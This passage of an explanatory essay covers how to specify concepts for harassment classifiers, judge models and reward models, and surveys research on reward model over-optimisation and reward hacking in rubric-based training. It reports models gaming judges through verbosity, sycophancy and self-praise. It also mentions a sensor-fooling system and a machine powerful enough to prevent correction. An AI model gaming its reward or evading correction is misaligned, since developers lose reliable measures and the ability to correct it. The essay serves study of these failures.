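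Guerdan and colleagues prove that the full distribution can be recovered from forced answers only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every set of verdicts a rater might find reasonable has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable. Alternatively, raters can tick every answer they find reasonable, producing what the researchers call a response set.

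Forced yes-or-no answers can also make a good judge look worse than a bad one. Suppose 20 of 100 messages are clearly harassment, 50 clearly aren't, and 30 could go either way, and people answer "no" to all 30 doubtful ones. Judge A sorts the messages into these three groups exactly as people do but answers "yes" to the doubtful ones, so it agrees with people on 70 messages. Judge B answers "no" to the doubtful ones but gets 10 of the clear messages wrong, so it agrees on 90. A team that chose the judge with the higher agreement would pick Judge B, even though Judge A made no mistakes.

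Something like this happened on a toxic-comment task in an early version of the study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges by agreement with forced answers, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the judges were ranked by agreement with response sets instead, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The final version covers 11 tasks and nine models, and Guerdan and colleagues report that the usual method selected judges that did up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The rankings matter little now that the models are old, but newer models also have to settle doubtful cases when a prompt requires one answer.

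Guerdan and colleagues want whoever uses the verdicts to decide how to handle doubtful cases. Using the same ratings, a children's platform might hide every message that could reasonably count as harassment, while a forum for political debate might hide only the clear cases. But response sets work only if raters notice when a second reading is reasonable, and a rater with firm opinions may tick one box every time.

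### Does the test assume what it is meant to check?

Every test set presupposes some statement of the concept, even if the statement is only an instruction to annotators. Whoever builds the crossed set has already decided that a real target matters and an insulting word does not. The edits about Priya are useful only to someone who knows which of them should change the verdict, and response sets depend on how the raters understood the question. A test can therefore show at most that a model departs from the presupposed statement.

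Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three example images of each class and asked them to classify new ones. The majority answer matched the intended class only 63% of the time, largely because people had trouble telling fuzzy edges from clean ones. Lovering and Pavlick didn't conclude that the classes were wrong, because they had drawn the images from a rule that defined the correct answers. A team building a harassment classifier can set its own policy, but it can't define harassment itself in the same way.

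The team tests the model against its definition, and the definition against people's judgements. Those judgements can be a useful starting point even though they may be mistaken. Cronbach and Meehl answer a similar worry about circularity with the history of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and they took an interest in the column of mercury because its height roughly agreed with what they felt. They then found that different observers read the same height, and that samples of one material always melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why. By then people could use the thermometer to correct the sense of touch that had first given them reason to trust it.

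A team can improve its concept of harassment in the same way. It starts from moderators' judgements, writes a definition that fits most of them, and looks at the cases where the two conflict. Sometimes the team will change the definition, and sometimes a moderator will admit she was inconsistent. The process is circular only in that the definition and the judgements are each used to correct the other.

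The comparison with thermometers is limited, because harassment has few checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion, as melting points did for the makers of thermometers. It helps somewhat to measure whether recipients block the sender or leave the platform. But the platform itself decides part of what counts as harassment, and no measurement can show that decision to be false.

Cronbach and Meehl also discuss Alfred Binet's intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because it tended to agree with schoolteachers. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists assumed the teachers were wrong. This may have been progress, as it was with the thermometer. Or psychologists may have gradually replaced their original concept with one that was easier to measure. One can't tell which from the score alone.

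This circularity is harmful when the test and the classifier share errors, as when both rely on labels from the same faulty text. The team would do better to take some test verdicts from another source, such as the messages' recipients, or moderators who judged the messages before the text was written. It should also write down in advance which results would count against the classifier. Otherwise it can explain away every failure by adjusting the concept. Cronbach and Meehl say that nobody can maintain a claim to validity despite repeated negative results.

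One team's validation doesn't automatically carry over to another team. Cronbach and Meehl observe that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. A platform that buys a harassment classifier should ask the vendor for its definition of harassment as well as the classifier's accuracy figures. If the platform rejects that definition, it has to validate the classifier again for its own concept.

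## How should a specification treat unforeseen cases?

A team can validate a classifier only on cases it has collected or thought of. Later the classifier will receive other cases, either because the world has changed or because somebody is searching for inputs that score well.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition of death to illustrate a change in the world. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. A stopped heart was easy to check for, and the other features of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain, came with it. Then medicine advanced, and someone whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. The surgeons' work separated a stopped heart from the other features of death, even though they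 weren't looking for a loophole in the definition.

Searching for high scores tends to turn up cases where the score no longer tracks the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose planners judge nail factories by the total weight of nails they produce. Among factories that make ordinary nails, weight is a good guide to which ones are productive. But once managers' bonuses depend on weight, managers can raise it by making a few enormous nails that no carpenter can use.

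A platform that uses a harassment classifier may add voice messages, which nobody had in mind when writing the policy, and users may try different spellings until the classifier misses one. With a reward model, this search happens automatically, because training pushes the language model towards whatever scores well.

### Why accuracy on ordinary cases is not enough

Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in every 1,000 sensibly but gives the remaining one, which is nonsense, the highest score of all. On a random sample of answers it looks almost perfect. Now an engineer uses it to pick the best of n answers. The chance that the winner is nonsense is

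1 − 0.999ⁿ

or 0.1% for one answer, 63% for 1,000 answers and 99.3% for 5,000. An accuracy figure gives every answer the same weight, but the engineer keeps only the top-scoring answer, and all of this model's mistakes are at the top. Training can do more damage than picking, because it can make common an answer that the original model would hardly ever have written.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a reward model affects language models, using models that are now old. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising,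 a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

When the researchers picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

and when they used reinforcement learning, it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where a randomly chosen answer would do as well. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using at most 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

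Gao and colleagues think the gold score declines mainly because the answers leave the range the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better within that range but stop being better somewhere outside it. The nail factory fails in the same way. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score comes with half a point of true quality on average. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

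One of their results supports using ordinary accuracy to judge proxies. They found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons held up equally well against optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. But all these proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model. Malik and colleagues tested more varied reward models, and those with a wide range of benchmark scores gave about equally good results in training.

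The experiment also can't reveal a mismatch between the raters' labels and what people want, since the gold model is correct by definition. Its basic finding has held up, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the study as its closest experimental precedent. Doing without a reward model doesn't help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices.

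### Gaming a rubric

A rubric lists its criteria, which might leave less room for this kind of search. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using medical and scientific questions that each had their own rubric. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on scores from a judge model that decided which criteria each answer met. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

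At regular checkpoints, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The table compares these errors with how often each judge had agreed with the panel's majority on the untrained model's answers.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement before training | New credits that were wrong |
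|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The levels in the last column are hard to interpret because doubtful criteria are over-represented. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on a doubtful criterion will "newly" credit it repeatedly. The rise in these levels is better evidence, because it shows that the weaker judge's new credits became less trustworthy during training. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

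The largest group of errors involved criteria with several parts. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to name a drug and warn about its side effects, a judge may pass an answer that only names the drug. Judges also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted anything on the right topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same.

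Training with a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. Strong models that graded by the rubric still preferred the trained model's answers, while strong models asked about overall quality preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, and most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this encouraged long answers with many claims, though their evidence is correlational.

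*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the ways models exploit rubrics. It cites two partial remedies, adding criteria for what an answer must not do and changing the rubric during training.

Developers can also watch for when the search begins to do harm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and treats a widening gap between their scores as the sign of gaming. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's curve by a constant. This is true if the judge adds the same amount to every score, but if the stronger judge unfairly penalizes long answers, the gap will widen as answers get longer, even if the training judge is right.

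Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop training that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the model when the rubric is removed. Over training, this difference tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not have been used to choose an earlier stopping point.

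### Dogs, wolves and precedents

The order in which new cases arrive can also change the concept. Suppose the child who has seen only small black dogs next sees wolves and Saint Bernards. She might reasonably decide that all of these are dogs. If she later meets every kind of animal and extends her revised concept, she ends up with a category of dogs and wolves. If she had instead excluded the Saint Bernards, she might have ended up with a category of small dogs. If she had met all the animals at once, the ordinary category of dogs would probably have stood out.

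Under a simple rule of precedent, the order in which cases arrive can change how they are classified. Suppose a moderator first rules that 30 messages after a request to stop are harassment, then extends that ruling to any case within five messages of one already ruled harassment. If cases with 26, 22, 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2 messages arrive in that order, all of them count as harassment. If the case with two messages arrives first, it doesn't count, because it is 28 messages away from the only precedent.

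The moderator could avoid this drift by comparing each case only with the original ruling, but then the concept could never grow much. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI researcher, gives an example of gradual extension that went well. The American founders wrote that all men are created equal, and later generations extended that idea to votes for women, which the founders had not intended. He also points out that one concept can develop into several. "Temperature" now refers both to a quantity in physics and to how hot something feels, and both meanings come from the same everyday idea. When a concept splits like this, examples alone don't determine which meaning a specification should adopt.

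### Five ways to handle a new case

The remedies below differ in what a team has to supply and in who ends up making the decision.

| Remedy | What it needs | Who decides the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only what is close to known cases | Positive examples and a measure of closeness | The builders, in advance, by choosing the measure |
| Ask when the remaining rules disagree | Labelled examples and a list of candidate rules | The person who answers the question |
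| Train classifiers that disagree, then choose | Labelled examples and unlabelled new cases | Whoever labels the disputed cases |
| State the purpose of the rule | A written purpose | The moderator or judge model that applies it |
| Revise the text | A new case and a written rule | Whoever has authority over the text |

### Staying close to known cases

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* starts with a guessing game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules fit these examples.

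| Rule | Numbers from 1 to 100 that it accepts |
|---|---|
| Odd | 50 |
| Odd, from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime, from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Exactly 3, 5, 13 or 19 | 4 |

A learner that selects rules only for simplicity will choose "odd", which also covers enormous numbers quite unlike the examples. A conservative concept is a rule that is still fairly simple but accepts as little as possible, such as either of the two middle rules.

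Arbital applies this to a machine that has to make a burrito. If its builders rely on negative examples, they have to show it a burrito containing each possible poison, such as botulinum toxin or ricin. A conservative learner that has seen only wholesome burritos might exclude all the poisoned ones, because each would differ from every positive example. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* makes a related proposal to drop the negative examples and mark out a region that contains no edge cases.

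A reader commenting on the Arbital entry suggests that this amounts to a heavy penalty for false positives. But penalizing false positives in the training data would not be enough. In the number game, "odd" makes no false positives among the seven labelled numbers, so even an enormous penalty would not rule it out. The learner has to treat unfamiliar cases cautiously before anyone has labelled them.

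The specification also needs the right measure of how close two situations are. Taylor et al. (2016) describe a system that has to put a sandwich in a room and checks its work with a camera and a scale. A printed photograph and a rock of the right weight would give the same readings as a real sandwich. Taylor et al. suggest comparing situations by what the system expects to observe later, since moving the camera would reveal the photograph. But a system that fed its own sensors a complete simulation would pass this test too.

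Support for conservative concepts comes mostly from argument, not experiments. Developers use a similar idea in training when they penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A narrow boundary also makes the system reject good cases that are new. A team therefore has to decide which category to define narrowly. A classifier that flags only familiar kinds of harassment lets new kinds through, while one that allows only familiar kinds of harmless messages blocks new kinds of jokes. Arbital acknowledges that a strong enough search may find a bad case inside even a narrow boundary.

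### Asking when the candidates disagree

A learner can keep all four rules instead of choosing the narrowest, and ask about a number on which they differ. Two of the rules accept 9 and two reject it, so asking about 9 rules out two of them. One more question, about 21 or 7, identifies the intended rule. If all the candidate rules agree on a number, the learner classifies it without asking.

A learner can keep a short list of candidate rules and ask for guidance when they disagree about a case. The list has to be short because a learner that kept every logically possible rule would have to ask about every case. But if the builders leave out the right rule, the remaining ones may all give the same wrong answer, and the learner won't ask. Search makes this failure more likely because it tends to find inputs that all the candidates overrate.

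Some candidate meanings can count more than others. In an exchange on Arbital, one contributor proposed assigning a probability to each possible meaning of "burrito" and making the object most likely to be a burrito, but added that this depends on having good probabilities. A classifier could also use such probabilities to decide when a question is worth a person's time.

### Training classifiers that disagree

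Four number rules are easy to list, but a neural network doesn't come with a list of the rules that fit its data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* produces a short list by training one network with two outputs, or "heads". In its running example, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. Both heads must label these pictures correctly and make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled pictures from the new environment. Requiring only disagreement wouldn't be enough, because one head could rely on the background and the other could reverse the first head's answers. A person then labels the pictures on which the heads differ most, and the engineers keep the more accurate head.

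The researchers tested the method on birds, using training photographs in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst. Their method reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two heads trained in the ordinary way. Using new labels to choose between the ordinary heads raised their accuracy only to 36.0%, so asking a person helped little when the heads were too alike. With four labelled pictures from the new environment, the method also did better than two rival methods with 128.

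The method about doubles the time and memory each training step takes, which is a modest burden. Its need for unlabelled pictures from the new environment is more restrictive. Its results also vary. On a collection of celebrity photographs, it scored only 55.0% in the worst group, while an older method scored 81.1% when its developers could tune it with labels for each group.

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built a harder test for such methods. In *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, every labelled photograph of a smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it, and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A classifier might learn to sort the photographs by expression or by word, and neither is wrong until somebody decides what the classifier is for. The algorithm has to find both interpretations. A person can then choose between them by labelling one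 picture in which the face and word conflict, and that choice applies to every other conflicting picture.

The benchmark scores the two classifiers together on equal numbers of all four combinations of face and word. If both classify by the word, one is always right and the other is right half the time, so only an average above 75% counts as progress. In the benchmark's hardest settings, the face and word conflict in few of the unlabelled pictures. The method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* works best when they conflict in about half, because it trains the two classifiers to give independent answers. If only 10% of the pictures contain a conflict, the correct face classifier and the correct word classifier agree on the other 90%. Their answers then share about 0.53 bits of information out of a possible 1, so the training procedure penalises the pair it should find. Aligned AI reported a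 score of 92.5% at the 10% level with its own method, which it had not yet published.

One reader of the benchmark asked how to stop contestants from cropping the pictures to separate the face from the word, and was told that contestants would be asked not to cheat. Another reader remarked that a company buying a safety system would want this kind of knowledge built in. But if a team can already state which two attributes it has confused, it can make pictures that separate them and doesn't need the algorithm.

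Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that the unlabelled data determine which readings an algorithm finds. For example, a classifier might have to distinguish pictures of one zero above another from pictures of one 1 above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also distinguish the pictures. If the unlabelled pictures contain a zero above a 1, the algorithm can separate the top digit from the bottom digit. If they contain digits with mismatched halves, it can separate other features. Using unlabelled data suits a team whose world has changed, because the team can collect pictures from the new world. A search, however, may produce cases nobody has collected. For a reward model, the team could at least add answers from late in training, after the language model has begun to exploit the reward model.

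### Stating the purpose

A specification can explain what a rule is for. Suppose the harassment team adds to its definition that the aim is to stop people from making others afraid or unwilling to use the service. A moderator who reviews the thirtieth "please write back" can see that the rule should cover it, although the message contains no insult or threat. Similarly, if the purpose of banning vehicles from the park is to keep it safe and quiet, the ban should not cover Fuller's memorial truck.

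This remedy requires an unusual stated attribute, one that describes the effect the rule should have instead of the cases it covers. It needs no new examples and lets the reader decide at once, but it also gives the reader a lot of discretion. A minister who receives a tenth hostile question from a journalist may well become unwilling to use the service, so the journalist seems to count as a harasser under the rule's purpose. The team would have to add that the rule must not shield officials from criticism, and readers would then have to weigh the two aims against each other.

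There is little direct evidence on how well purpose clauses work. Among other instructions, He and colleagues told their judge models to follow a rule's purpose, but the experiment measured only agreement. The results from the medical and scientific rubrics are somewhat more encouraging, because judges asked about overall quality noticed a decline that the listed criteria had missed. However, those judges were not used in training. If developers use a judge's view of the purpose as the reward, a language model can learn to exploit that judge too. It would be safer to keep some judgements about the purpose out of training and use them only as a check.

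### Revising the text

Legislators and dictionary editors revise their definitions when cases arise that the old ones handle badly. Doctors now generally define death as brain death, and Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to change again if medicine learns to repair brains. The Cisco team does much the same when it amends its specifications after investigating disagreements between models. This approach requires a written rule that somebody can amend, and its advantage is that a person with authority decides the new case knowing the facts.

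A team that relies on examples can revise too, by collecting new labels and retraining. Gao and colleagues estimated what this might gain for reward models. If developers divide the optimisation into k equal rounds and train a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by

βd log k

Going from one round to two would then gain as much as going from two to four. This estimate comes from their fitted curve and relies on simplifying assumptions, which they did not test. More rounds also would not reduce the loss from random error in the reward model.

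Revising a specification after an unforeseen case doesn't help the people that case has already harmed. This matters more when a system is searching for ways to satisfy the specification. A harassment team can correct its policy a few days after it fails, but Yudkowsky's objection about the smiling faces was that a powerful enough machine might leave nobody able to make the correction.

Each revision also starts from the previous text, so it can cause the same drift as the moderator's precedents. A team can guard against this by keeping its original examples and the reasons for every ruling, and checking each new draft against all of them.
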